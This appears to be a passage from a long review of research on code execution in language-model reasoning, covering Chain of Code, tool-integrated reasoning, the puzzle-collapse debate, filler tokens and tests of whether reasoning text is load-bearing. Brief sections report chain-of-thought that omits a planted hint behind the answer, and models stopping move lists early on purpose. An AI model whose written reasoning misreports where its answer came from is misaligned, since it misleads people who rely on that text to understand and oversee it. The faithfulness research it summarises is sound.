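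A few misread sentences can cause scores this low. Suppose a story describes 11 tunnels and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that reads each sentence correctly 98.6% of the time will get 86% of the stories right, but at 87.5% it will get only 23% right. Reading errors accumulate as calculation errors do, and an interpreter removes only the calculation errors. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prose, though, because the story and the points are different tasks, and no model wrote code for the same graph in formal notation.

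### Lines that Python can't run

A program can leave some steps to the model's judgement. In Chain of Code, the model writes a program that can call functions nobody has defined, and then supplies their results itself. To count the countries in a list of places someone has visited, for example, the program calls `get_country` on each place. Python raises an error because the function doesn't exist. The model then receives the question, the earlier lines of the program and the current values of the variables, and gives India as the country for Mumbai. Python adds India to a set, which ignores repeats, and counts the set after the last place.

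Li and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard with this method and 72% with chain-of-thought. Splitting the benchmark's 23 tasks into two types shows where the 12-point gain came from.

| Method | Language tasks (%) | Algorithmic tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 67 | 41 |
| Chain-of-thought | 74 | 71 |
| Program, Python only | 18 | 80 |
| Program, model only, with intermediate values | 68 | 58 |
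| Chain of Code | 74 | 95 |

On the language tasks, Chain of Code only matched chain-of-thought on average, so the structure of a program added nothing where the work was mostly judgement. Python alone scored zero on many of these tasks because the programs depended on functions that didn't exist. On GSM8K, Python alone scored 71%, and letting the model supply missing results added nothing, because no line of those programs needed judgement once the model had written them.

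In the Hyperbaton task, the model chooses the phrase whose adjectives are in the usual English order, as in "small square grey". The program contains the rule that size comes before shape and shape before colour. The model classifies each adjective, and Python compares their positions. Chain of Code scored 98%, compared with 64% for chain-of-thought. The score was 62% when the model had to work through the whole program itself because Python couldn't run all of it.

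Such tasks are rare in BIG-Bench Hard. Across all 23 tasks, switching between Python and the model line by line scored an average of only 2 points more than handing the whole program to the model whenever Python failed. Hyperbaton alone contributes 1.6 points to that difference.

Chain of Code did worse than chain-of-thought on ten of the 23 tasks. The largest loss was on Ruin Names, which asks which small change to a name is funny. Chain of Code scored 55%, chain-of-thought 70% and direct answering 76%. Splitting the question into functions that the model evaluates separately apparently loses what makes the joke work as a whole.

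People also did part of the planning by putting three worked examples from the same task in the prompts. On some tasks a single program solves every question, so the model only had to copy it and change the inputs. Where Python could run that program, Chain of Code averaged 100% and chain-of-thought 61%. When the examples came from other tasks, the model had to find its own method, and Chain of Code's overall lead shrank from 12 points to 6. With a version of Google's PaLM 2, both methods scored 47% in this setting.

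### Tasks on which code does worse

When a model has to choose its own method, code can do worse than text even on tasks that a program could solve perfectly. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, tested six models on 14 such tasks. In one condition they told the model to answer only in text, and in another to write only code, which they then ran. GPT-4o did better with text on nine of the tasks. The table gives its accuracy on six of the 14 tasks, including two where code did much better.

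| Task | Text (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Working out dates | 88 | 64 |
| BoxLift, assigning lifters to heavy boxes | 57 | 30 |
| Game of 24, combining numbers to make 24 | 23 | 5 |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 91 | 79 |
| Multiplying numbers | 38 | 100 |
| Finding letters in a word | 71 | 100 |

In the Game of 24, a short program could try every order of the numbers and every operation. Models told to use code often guessed an expression instead, then wrote a program that only calculated it. With a longer prompt from AutoGen, a framework for running AI agents, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5% to 88%. Python was equally reliable with both prompts, so the gain must have come from a better choice of method. The same prompt left GPT-4o mini at 13%, which suggests that prompting alone is not enough for some models.

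BoxLift needs a longer program that checks the limits on each lifter, searches for a good assignment and keeps track of the boxes. One of the programs GPT-4o wrote for it never finished running. GPT-4o did worse with code than in text, but OpenAI's o1-preview scored 56% in text and 86% with code, so GPT-4o's loss comes more from the programs it wrote than from the task itself.

The dates are a better example of language that gets lost in code. In one question, Jane left her job on 20 March 2020, 176 days have passed, and the model has to give the date a year before today. In text, GPT-4o worked out that today is 12 September 2020 and answered 12 September 2019. Its program took "today" from the computer's clock and ignored the 176 days. Chen and colleagues blame the code format for restricting the model's reasoning. Here the model may simply have written the standard line of Python for today's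 date, instead of using what "today" meant in the question.

Results on dates also depend heavily on the prompt. Programs scored 24 points lower than text here, and in Chain of Code's tests, programs run by Python alone scored 25 points lower than chain-of-thought. But with PAL's worked examples, programs scored 11 points higher than chain-of-thought on a similar set of questions (76.2% to 64.8%). Examples can show the model how to turn phrases about time into code, which makes it hard to list tasks that are "bad for code".

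Models also have to decide whether to use code. When GPT-4o could call an interpreter but didn't have to, it multiplied small numbers correctly in text and used code for very large ones. It made its mistakes on mid-sized numbers, where it often relied on text. Its overall accuracy was 84%, while the weaker GPT-4o mini, which began using code at smaller sizes, got every product right.

### Proofs and ideas

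All of these tasks have an answer that a program can compute or check against a key, but much of mathematics requires a proof. A program can confirm that the sum of two odd numbers is even for a million pairs, but it can't check every pair. The proof needs a small idea, which is to write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and notice that their sum is 2(a + b + 1).

Formal proof languages such as Lean let a computer check an argument like this. In Lean, the proof might look as follows:

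```lean
theorem sum_of_odds (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, rfl⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, rfl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by ring⟩
```

The lines that begin with `obtain` introduce a and b. The last line supplies a + b + 1, and the command `ring` checks the algebra. This is the same division of labour as in PAL. Whoever writes the proof chooses the expression, and the computer does the routine part.

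Proof languages therefore let running code check arguments as well as calculate. A model can try many proofs and keep one that passes, without having to judge for itself whether a long argument is sound. Software can also find some proofs by itself, as Z3 did for the ProofWriter problems and `ring` does for routine algebra. For harder theorems, the model still has to find the key construction or intermediate result.

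The model or a person also has to state the theorem correctly in Lean, because Lean checks the formal statement, not the English one. If a translation accidentally assumes that a number is both odd and even, Lean will accept a proof of anything about that number. According to Pan and colleagues, earlier research showed that language models can translate a considerable fraction of mathematical problems into languages like Lean. They can still mistranslate a problem, just as they can misread a sentence in SatLM.

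None of this requires stating the idea in English first, since a model can write Lean directly. He and colleagues note that Google's and OpenAI's entries to the International Mathematical Olympiad worked without code or proof assistants. Those entries used only ordinary written mathematics, so they can't show whether a model with a proof checker would still need written mathematics.

Researchers can't answer that question with the usual CoT gain either, because when a problem asks for a proof, the steps are the answer and there is no direct answer to compare them with. They could instead have one model write Lean proofs immediately and again after reasoning in prose, with the same total number of tokens each time, and compare how many proofs Lean accepts.

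## Whether code replaces long reasoning or works inside it

In PAL, the model wrote one program, Python ran it once, and the result was the answer. Current systems let a model write a long chain of thought, stop partway to run code, and continue reasoning from the result. Code could shorten that reasoning, replace it, or extend it to problems the model couldn't otherwise solve.

### Think, run, read, revise

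Suppose the problem is to find every three-digit number that equals 11 times the sum of the squares of its digits. The model might first reason that there are only 900 candidates, so a program can try them all. It then writes one:

```python
for n in range(100, 1000):
    digits = [int(d) for d in str(n)]
    if n == 11 * sum(digits):
        print(n)
```

The software around the model runs this code and adds its output, 198, to the text. The model continues from there and checks the result. The squares of the digits add up to 1 + 81 + 64 = 146, and 11 × 146 is 1,606, so 198 is wrong. The model then finds that the program adds the digits instead of their squares. It changes the condition to `n == 11 * sum(d * d for d in digits)`, and the software runs the new version, which prints 550 and 803. Both pass the check, so the model gives them as its answer.

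*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) studies what distinguishes models that reason well with a code interpreter. In its training method, the model first imitates worked examples that combine prose, code and interpreter output, learning to write the prose and code but not to predict the output. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct final answers and penalises wrong ones. The reward doesn't directly favour code or prose, so the model can learn whatever mixture gets answers right.

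The strongest models used words such as "wait" and "check" more often. They also checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts, and worked backwards from the target more often. All the models broke problems into parts, so this didn't distinguish the strong models from the weak ones. These are correlations, so the behaviors may not be what makes the strongest models better.

Two further experiments tested the cause more directly. In one, the team replaced the marker that ends the model's thinking with a word such as "wait", which forced it to reason for longer before writing code. This helped on mathematics, ordering and optimisation problems but had mixed results on spatial, logical and search problems. In the other, they added examples of the useful habits to the training data. Accuracy rose for two of the three models, but Qwen3-8B did worse. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5,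 the gain was 6.3% after imitation and 10.7% after reinforcement learning. The prose around the code therefore seems to contribute to success, though not for every model or task.

### Saving tokens and solving new problems

A code interpreter can save tokens on problems the model could also solve in writing at greater length, or it can let the model solve problems it would fail however much it could realistically write. To show a saving, an experiment has to compare output lengths at similar accuracy, while showing that new problems become solvable requires finding ones the model keeps failing without the interpreter.

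Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that tools can both replace long reasoning and work inside it. Their first proof assumes a black box that returns *m* random bits, fixed for each input. A model with access can look up the bits, while a model without it has to guess them and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The proof is correct, but it fits a search engine better than a Python interpreter, whose results follow from rules that a model could in principle apply itself.

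Lin and Xu's second argument is that code can be much shorter than written working. A program that checks ten million numbers in a loop takes a few dozen tokens, while written working has to mention every number. Under any token limit, code can therefore solve some problems whose written working would be too long. In practice, errors would usually derail the written working long before it reached the limit. The saving disappears if the model has to read a long output, because Lin and Xu also count the tokens in the interpreter's output.

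### A circuit with hidden terms

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested models on a task where the amount of exact calculation can grow while the method stays the same. The model has to find the next term of a hidden logical circuit.

In a small version, the circuit has four input bits, A to D, and each term is true when two particular bits are both on. The known terms are "A and B" (term 1) and "B and C" (term 2), and the model has to find term 3. Term 3 is active in every example, but terms 1 and 2 may or may not be. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of active terms are true.

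| Bits that are on | Active known terms | Output | True known terms | So term 3 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 1 | 0 | 1 | True |
| A, C, D | 1 and 2 | 1 | None | True |
| A, B, C | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 and 2 | False |
| B, C, D | 2 | 1 | 2 | False |

The solver sees the first three columns and has to work out the other two. In the first row, term 1 is true, so an output of 0 means term 3 must also be true. Term 3 is true only in the first two rows, and only bits A and D are on in both, so term 3 is "A and D". A solver that ignored the known terms and looked only at rows with an output of 1 would answer "C and D".

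The real test has 32 examples and 12 bits in this role, three of which appear in each term. Its depth is the number of known terms, about half of which are active in any example. At depth 255, the solver has to evaluate roughly 4,000 terms across all the examples, and one mistake reverses its conclusion about an example. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right less than 0.5% of the time.

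Koplow and colleagues gave the task to two commercial models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, at high reasoning effort. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

| Depth | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

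Four of Sol's requests with code at depth 255 failed because the servers were overloaded. Sol still scores 88% if those are counted as wrong. Without tools, both models could do the task at depth 15 but could rarely do it at depth 127, so their higher scores with code at the larger depths are strong evidence that code made new problems solvable. The team tested no depths between 15 and 127, so the results don't show where the decline began.

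Writing a program might have helped even if nobody ran it, for instance by giving the model a clearer method or more chances to revise. To test this, the team let two smaller models, the 4- and 30-billion-parameter thinking versions of Qwen3, solve a step at depth 31 with code. The team then gave them the examples for the next step and told them they could no longer run code. The successful program and its output remained in the models' context, and each model could revise its answer up to three times. The 4B model went from 0.2% correct on its first attempt to 0% after revisions, and the 30B model stayed at 0.4%, so neither did better than guessing.

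Having a correct program in view didn't measurably help these two models unless something ran it. But both were already close to guessing at this depth without tools, so the control couldn't have detected a small benefit. A better test would use the frontier models at a depth where they still solve some problems without tools, but the team didn't run this control on them.

Reasoning still helped when the models could run code. The versions of Qwen3 without thinking also improved with code, but their accuracy still fell with depth, while the thinking versions stayed accurate. The 30B thinking model often needed only one program at depth 127, while the 4B model needed several rounds of running and repairing its code.

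The team built this task to require exact bookkeeping. They generated the circuits at random so no model could have memorised them, and chose the inputs so that an output reveals almost nothing until the solver removes the effect of the known terms. A short program can solve the task at every depth, so greater depth adds a lot of execution and hardly any planning. Koplow and colleagues argue that the task is general because a large enough circuit of this kind can represent any computable function. Most ordinary problems still differ from it because they have shortcuts, and this benchmark deliberately blocks the obvious ones.

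Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a similar gap on puzzles where a model has to find the moves that turn one arrangement of objects into another. Twelve models scored 17–42% with chain-of-thought and 76–94% with tools. A program can search for the moves as well as keep track of the objects, so some of this gap comes from help with the search.

GPT-4o's accuracy without tools fell from 78% on puzzles that needed 10 moves to 34% on those that needed 30. Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that rises as the chain gets longer. For GPT-4o, they use a rate that starts at about 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The chance of a chain with no errors then falls to one half after 22 steps, compared with about 34 steps at a constant 2%.

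Accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 steps, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a limit of the architecture. Training on solutions of the ideal length raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, as we would expect from such a limit. But 19 to 31 steps can't be the general limit for exact written work, because GPT-5 kept a running total for over 2,100 steps in tests by Sinha and colleagues.

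### The argument over the collapsed puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues reported that models with and without thinking both failed on large puzzles, but the models had to list every move and couldn't run code. Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had confused solving a puzzle with typing out its solution. Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. When Lawsen asked instead for a Lua function that prints the moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were almost always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens.

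Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The puzzle is also a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled a correct function from memory. The result still shows that they could specify a full solution to a puzzle whose list of moves would have exceeded their output limits.

Lawsen also suggested that models stop early on purpose, because some wrote that they would cut the list short to save space. Deliberate stopping explains less of the collapse than it seems to. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that on puzzles with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40. A model that stops to save space leaves a correct but unfinished list. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, where two rows of checkers swap places. These findings fit Sinha and colleagues'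 view that the models fail in execution.

Lawsen also objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In that puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same point. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the unsolvable sizes, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They note that models already failed at the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

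Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, describe the collapse as an "agentic gap" rather than a limit of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues answer that allowing tools would defeat the purpose of the test, because programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare allowing tools to letting students use software in an exam on integration by hand. This is a good reason to ban code when testing how well a model executes steps in writing, but it doesn't help decide whether a model that can run code still benefits from long reasoning.

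Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, tested that on all four puzzles. They used DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with thinking off and on. Each model wrote a Python program, and Python ran it. The table shows how many of five runs succeeded, which was the same at all six sizes they tested, from 3 to 13.

| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking off | Qwen3, thinking on |
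|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks World | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| River Crossing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Code made thinking unnecessary on Tower of Hanoi. Even the models without thinking solved every size when they used code, whereas no model had solved nine or more disks without code. On Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, the models with thinking wrote a working program in all ten runs, and those without thinking did so in three of ten. There were only five runs per model, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Thinking apparently helps when a model has to devise a program, but not when it can recall one.

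The other two rows are less reliable. Song and colleagues say they kept the original boat sizes for River Crossing, yet they report that R1 solved it with 7 to 13 pairs, which is impossible with a boat that holds three. Either the boat was larger than they describe or the scoring accepted wrong solutions. Every model scored zero on Checker Jumping, although a short search program can solve the smallest size tested, so the prompts or the scoring may have been faulty. Song and colleagues' claim that reasoning models with tools consistently beat the others therefore depends mostly on the Blocks World results.

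They also tried two methods without an interpreter. One of them, in-model simulation, succeeded in 39 of 120 Tower of Hanoi runs across all models and sizes, the same number as ordinary prompting. This fits the near-tie that Tong and colleagues found. On Blocks World, it had 45 successes against 31 for ordinary prompting, though its prompt also included worked examples.

The other method was a scratchpad that let a model continue a long answer over as many as five responses. It didn't help on Tower of Hanoi, where the models succeeded 38 times. All four models failed every time with nine disks, even though the solution takes 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens, and would fit in a single response from any of them. This supports Shojaee and colleagues' view that length limits don't cause the collapse on puzzles of moderate size.

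### Competition mathematics

Unlike puzzles and circuits, which have a known procedure, competition problems usually require the solver to find one. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to use Python in its reasoning. They sampled 256 responses to each of 512 hard competition problems, with up to 16,384 tokens per response. The model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems at least once that the text-only model never solved, while the text-only model solved only 1.8% that the model with Python never did.

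Some of these differences are due to luck. A model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average would fail all 256 attempts about 43% of the time. But luck alone wouldn't produce eight times as many changes in one direction as in the other.

A more serious concern is that the text-only model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, without the additional training, so the training could account for part of the gain. Lin and Xu cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning without tools did not widen the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it, which makes training alone a less likely explanation.

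Lin and Xu also asked whether Python helped only with problems that suit a program. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how well each problem suited one, given the problem and the idea behind its solution. Python helped most on the problems that best suited a program, but it also raised the share solved at least once by about 9 percentage points on problems rated as depending mainly on insight.

The rating describes the known solution, though, and a problem with an elegant solution may also be solvable by brute force. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, the model found √3 as a candidate answer from a simple case, then tested it numerically on other cases before trying to prove it. Such tests can be enough to get the right answer without the insight the problem was meant to require. In another example, the model reasoned in prose to turn a geometry problem into an equation with two whole-number parameters,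 which let it use Python to search the possible pairs.

The team also trained versions of the model to run code earlier. On the 2025 AIME, these versions ran their first program about 1,000 tokens into the response, down from about 4,000, and the average number of programs rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Replacing some of the early prose with code didn't noticeably change this model's accuracy on the exam.

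Directly rewarding early code had made training unstable. This kind of reinforcement learning compares responses to the same problem, so when all of them are correct, the reward for correctness cancels out and only the reward for running code early remains. Training then penalised about half of the correct responses for running code later than average. The team solved this by limiting the bonus for early code so that training always treated a correct answer as good.

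### What happens to the length

In Koplow and colleagues' circuit task, running code often didn't make responses much shorter, which suggests that it didn't simply replace written calculation. At depth 31, total token use with code stayed within about 35% of its level without code. It rose most for the 4B models, which needed several programs, and often fell for the 30B models. These totals include text that a model rereads after each program, so they overstate how much it wrote. Even so, the main benefit of code on this task was higher accuracy, with little or no reduction in tokens.

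Song and colleagues report that tools didn't necessarily increase token use for Qwen3 with thinking on, and that simulation and the scratchpad reduced it most clearly on Checker Jumping and Blocks World. The reduction on Checker Jumping means little, because no method solved any of those puzzles. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning* also finds that models overthink less with tools, as measured by how efficiently they turn reasoning into correct answers.

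How much running code saves depends partly on when the model runs it. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), after a long stretch of thinking before the first tool call, everything that follows takes more computation, because the model has to keep processing that text in its context. *DeepTool* (2026) compares models that think between tool calls with models that only make the calls. Allowing a little thinking improved accuracy enough to justify its tokens, and sometimes reduced total token use, but allowing a very large amount brought diminishing returns.

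Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE-Bench*, compared models with and without tools and found that tools helped more consistently on questions that required searching for information than on mathematics. One lasting difficulty in mathematics was translating a problem faithfully into a form that a tool could use. From most of the existing datasets they used, they kept only the 500 questions that were hardest for Qwen3-4B without tools. This lowers that model's results without tools compared with a random sample, and so exaggerates its gain from tools.

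Using code can also weaken the reasoning that models still write out. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised final accuracy by up to 19.3 points. It also reports that models wrote shallower reasoning when they used tools, even when the answer was correct, and that their reasoning was less coherent the more often they called a tool. Some of that loss may be harmless, since readers don't need a written account of a multiplication done in Python, but it matters more when the problem asks for a proof.

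## What it means for reasoning text to be load-bearing

Reasoning text is *load-bearing* when the result depends on it. Code can do much of the work that a model would otherwise do in words, but that doesn't settle whether the text is load-bearing. Researchers have tested for this dependence in at least four ways.

| Test | Question | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Does accuracy fall without the text? | Make the model answer at once |
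| Substitutability | Does another medium do as well? | Use code, dots or bare numbers instead |
| Causal dependence | Does changing the text change the answer? | Insert a mistake and let the model continue |
| Faithfulness | Does the text report the computation that produced the answer? | Plant a hint and see whether the text mentions it |

The same text can pass one test and fail another. Written steps are necessary for long multiplications, because accuracy collapses without them, but they are also replaceable, because Python multiplies more accurately. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam, some answers depended on reasoning that barely improved accuracy overall. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that chain-of-thought raised accuracy there by only one point, yet cutting the reasoning short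 changed the answer about a quarter of the time.

An answer can also depend on text that misreports where the answer came from. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model adding up the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13, when the prompt contains a false hint that they total 32. The model might write 32 in its last step without mentioning the hint. Editing that step would probably change the answer, but a reader would think the model had made an arithmetic mistake.

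Papers use different names for these tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a "faithfulness" metric that checks whether the answer changes when the reasoning is replaced with three dots. By the definitions above, this metric measures causal dependence.

### How far models get without written steps

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff studied whether models need written reasoning by measuring how much they can do without it. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and AI safety. Special prompts and strict output formats kept the models from reasoning in writing before answering.

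The result is a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, on which a model succeeds half the time. For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve to its success rate:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log t)))

Here t is the time a person typically needs, and a and b describe the model. The horizon is the value of t at which b·log t equals a, which is about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Within single subject areas, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days, so the growth doesn't come from just one kind of question.

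Some benchmarks already had human times, and the team ran small trials to get them for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times. All the times are for a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. The growth rate stayed about the same when the team used only questions with measured times, which suggests that Claude's estimates didn't create the trend.

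The amount of computation in three minutes of human work varies, though. A person may spend those minutes trying to remember something that a model can recall at once, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall. The calculator has the opposite effect because it spares people arithmetic that the model has to do internally.

The team therefore also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, used in any correct answer across eight attempts. By that measure, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, meaning that without writing any reasoning, it can correctly answer about half the questions that took o3-mini that many tokens. Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task.

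Written reasoning still matters a great deal for long tasks. Ward and colleagues compare their trend with an earlier one for software tasks, where models could reason in writing and the horizon doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and the team concludes that most progress since then has come from written reasoning. That is plausible, but the trends come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the gain from CoT.

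### What meaningless tokens can do

Making a model answer immediately removes both the content of the reasoning steps and the extra computation that comes with writing them. Researchers can separate the two with *filler tokens*, which are meaningless text that is the same for every question, such as rows of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100.

Early models gained nothing from filler such as rows of dots, as Wei and colleagues found in 2022 and Lanham and colleagues found on eight tasks a year later. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that small models could learn to use filler with special training, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt then found that recent commercial models benefit without such training. On questions that link three facts, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

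In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The prompt had ten examples, each with a question, filler and an answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models, with no filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

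| Model | Arithmetic, none | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, none | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

With 1,000 problems in each setting, changes of up to about four points could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is much less reliable because its interface didn't let the team insert the filler, so the model had to write it. The reported margin of error also implies that only around 80 responses counted.

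Brauer and colleagues tested filler on two open models and read the models' internal states at each dot. On systems of equations such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21", filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When a question required recalling and adding two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared in the internal states early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

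The answers also depended on these internal states. Brauer and colleagues took the states at the dots from one system of equations and inserted them while the model solved a second system with the same arithmetic but a different hidden value. The answer changed 35% of the time, and 6% of the time it became the first system's answer. Some of the other changes may have occurred because the swap disrupted the model's processing, but disruption alone wouldn't favour the first system's answer.

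For some models, then, the content of the text can't explain all of its benefit. But filler can't do everything that written steps can. Unlike a written number, a dot carries no result back into the network, so all the computation over the dots must fit within one pass through the network's layers. Brauer and colleagues' readings fit this account, because the computation looked like ordinary direct answering spread over more positions. Baherwani and colleagues also report that filler helped much less than written reasoning on the same problems.

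Filler may also help for reasons unrelated to the problem. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-235B, the gain in multiplication remained when the network couldn't pass any information from the question to the filler, so the computation at those positions can't have been about the numbers in the question. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) also reports gains outside arithmetic, of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and school science questions, mostly for smaller models.

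### Numbers without sentences

Even if the content of the steps matters, it may not have to be in sentences. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply long numbers and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. The model needed written steps for larger problems, but accuracy didn't fall when the team removed every word from the multiplication steps and kept only the numbers and symbols.

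They then replaced each intermediate number with a single trained code that no person could read. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed, though it fell by about 9% on one of the larger grid sizes. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) extends the idea by training models to reason in abstract tokens that aren't words.

The answer also depended on the numbers in the working. In the product 8,493 × 7, the team changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model then wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451. Some changes had no effect, often because the model was multiplying by 0 or 1 and had learned to skip the working.

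This is the clearest evidence that written steps can serve as a calculator's memory. But both tasks always use the same procedure, which the model had learned in training, so the experiment can't show whether sentences help a model choose a method.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems whose steps a program can check. Some models learned from correct solutions, others from solutions with some of the text shuffled, and others from solutions taken from other problems. The training problems had up to 15 operations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

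| Training solutions | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |

The last model's written solutions were all unrelated to the question, yet it answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly. That average is misleading because it includes many short problems. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only about 20% of those with 15, and always answering zero would score about 15%. It had most likely learned to answer directly and ignore the content of the written solution.

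Light shuffling made no difference, although no shuffled solution could pass the checker. A few misplaced symbols make a solution invalid but leave most of the intermediate values readable. Heavier shuffling sharply reduced accuracy on hard problems. These results suggest that the steps for a hard problem need usable content, even if it is untidy. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a stronger result, that models trained on unrelated reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning, and better on unfamiliar problems. So how much the content matters seems to vary with the task.

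### Cutting the text short

Lanham and colleagues ran two tests of whether a 175-billion-parameter model's answers causally depend on its reasoning. In one, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In the other, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut or edited the text.

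| Task | CoT gain (points) | Cutting | Adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | +15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | +1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | +3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | +2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | +0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

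Algebra ranks first on every measure, but on the other tasks the accuracy gain from reasoning is a poor guide to how much the model used its reasoning text. On HellaSwag, the reasoning influenced the answers and made them worse. The scores for ARC are low because the model already got about 90% of those questions right without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the larger model's.

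These results are for one company's models from 2023. A more recent study appears to show that models write most of their reasoning after settling on an answer. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, report that 52% to 75% of the reasoning tokens on MATH-500 came after the answer was "recoverable". They cut the reasoning at nine points, starting at 10% of its length, and let the model continue eight times from each. The answer counted as recoverable once at least six or seven of the eight continuations got it right, depending on the model.

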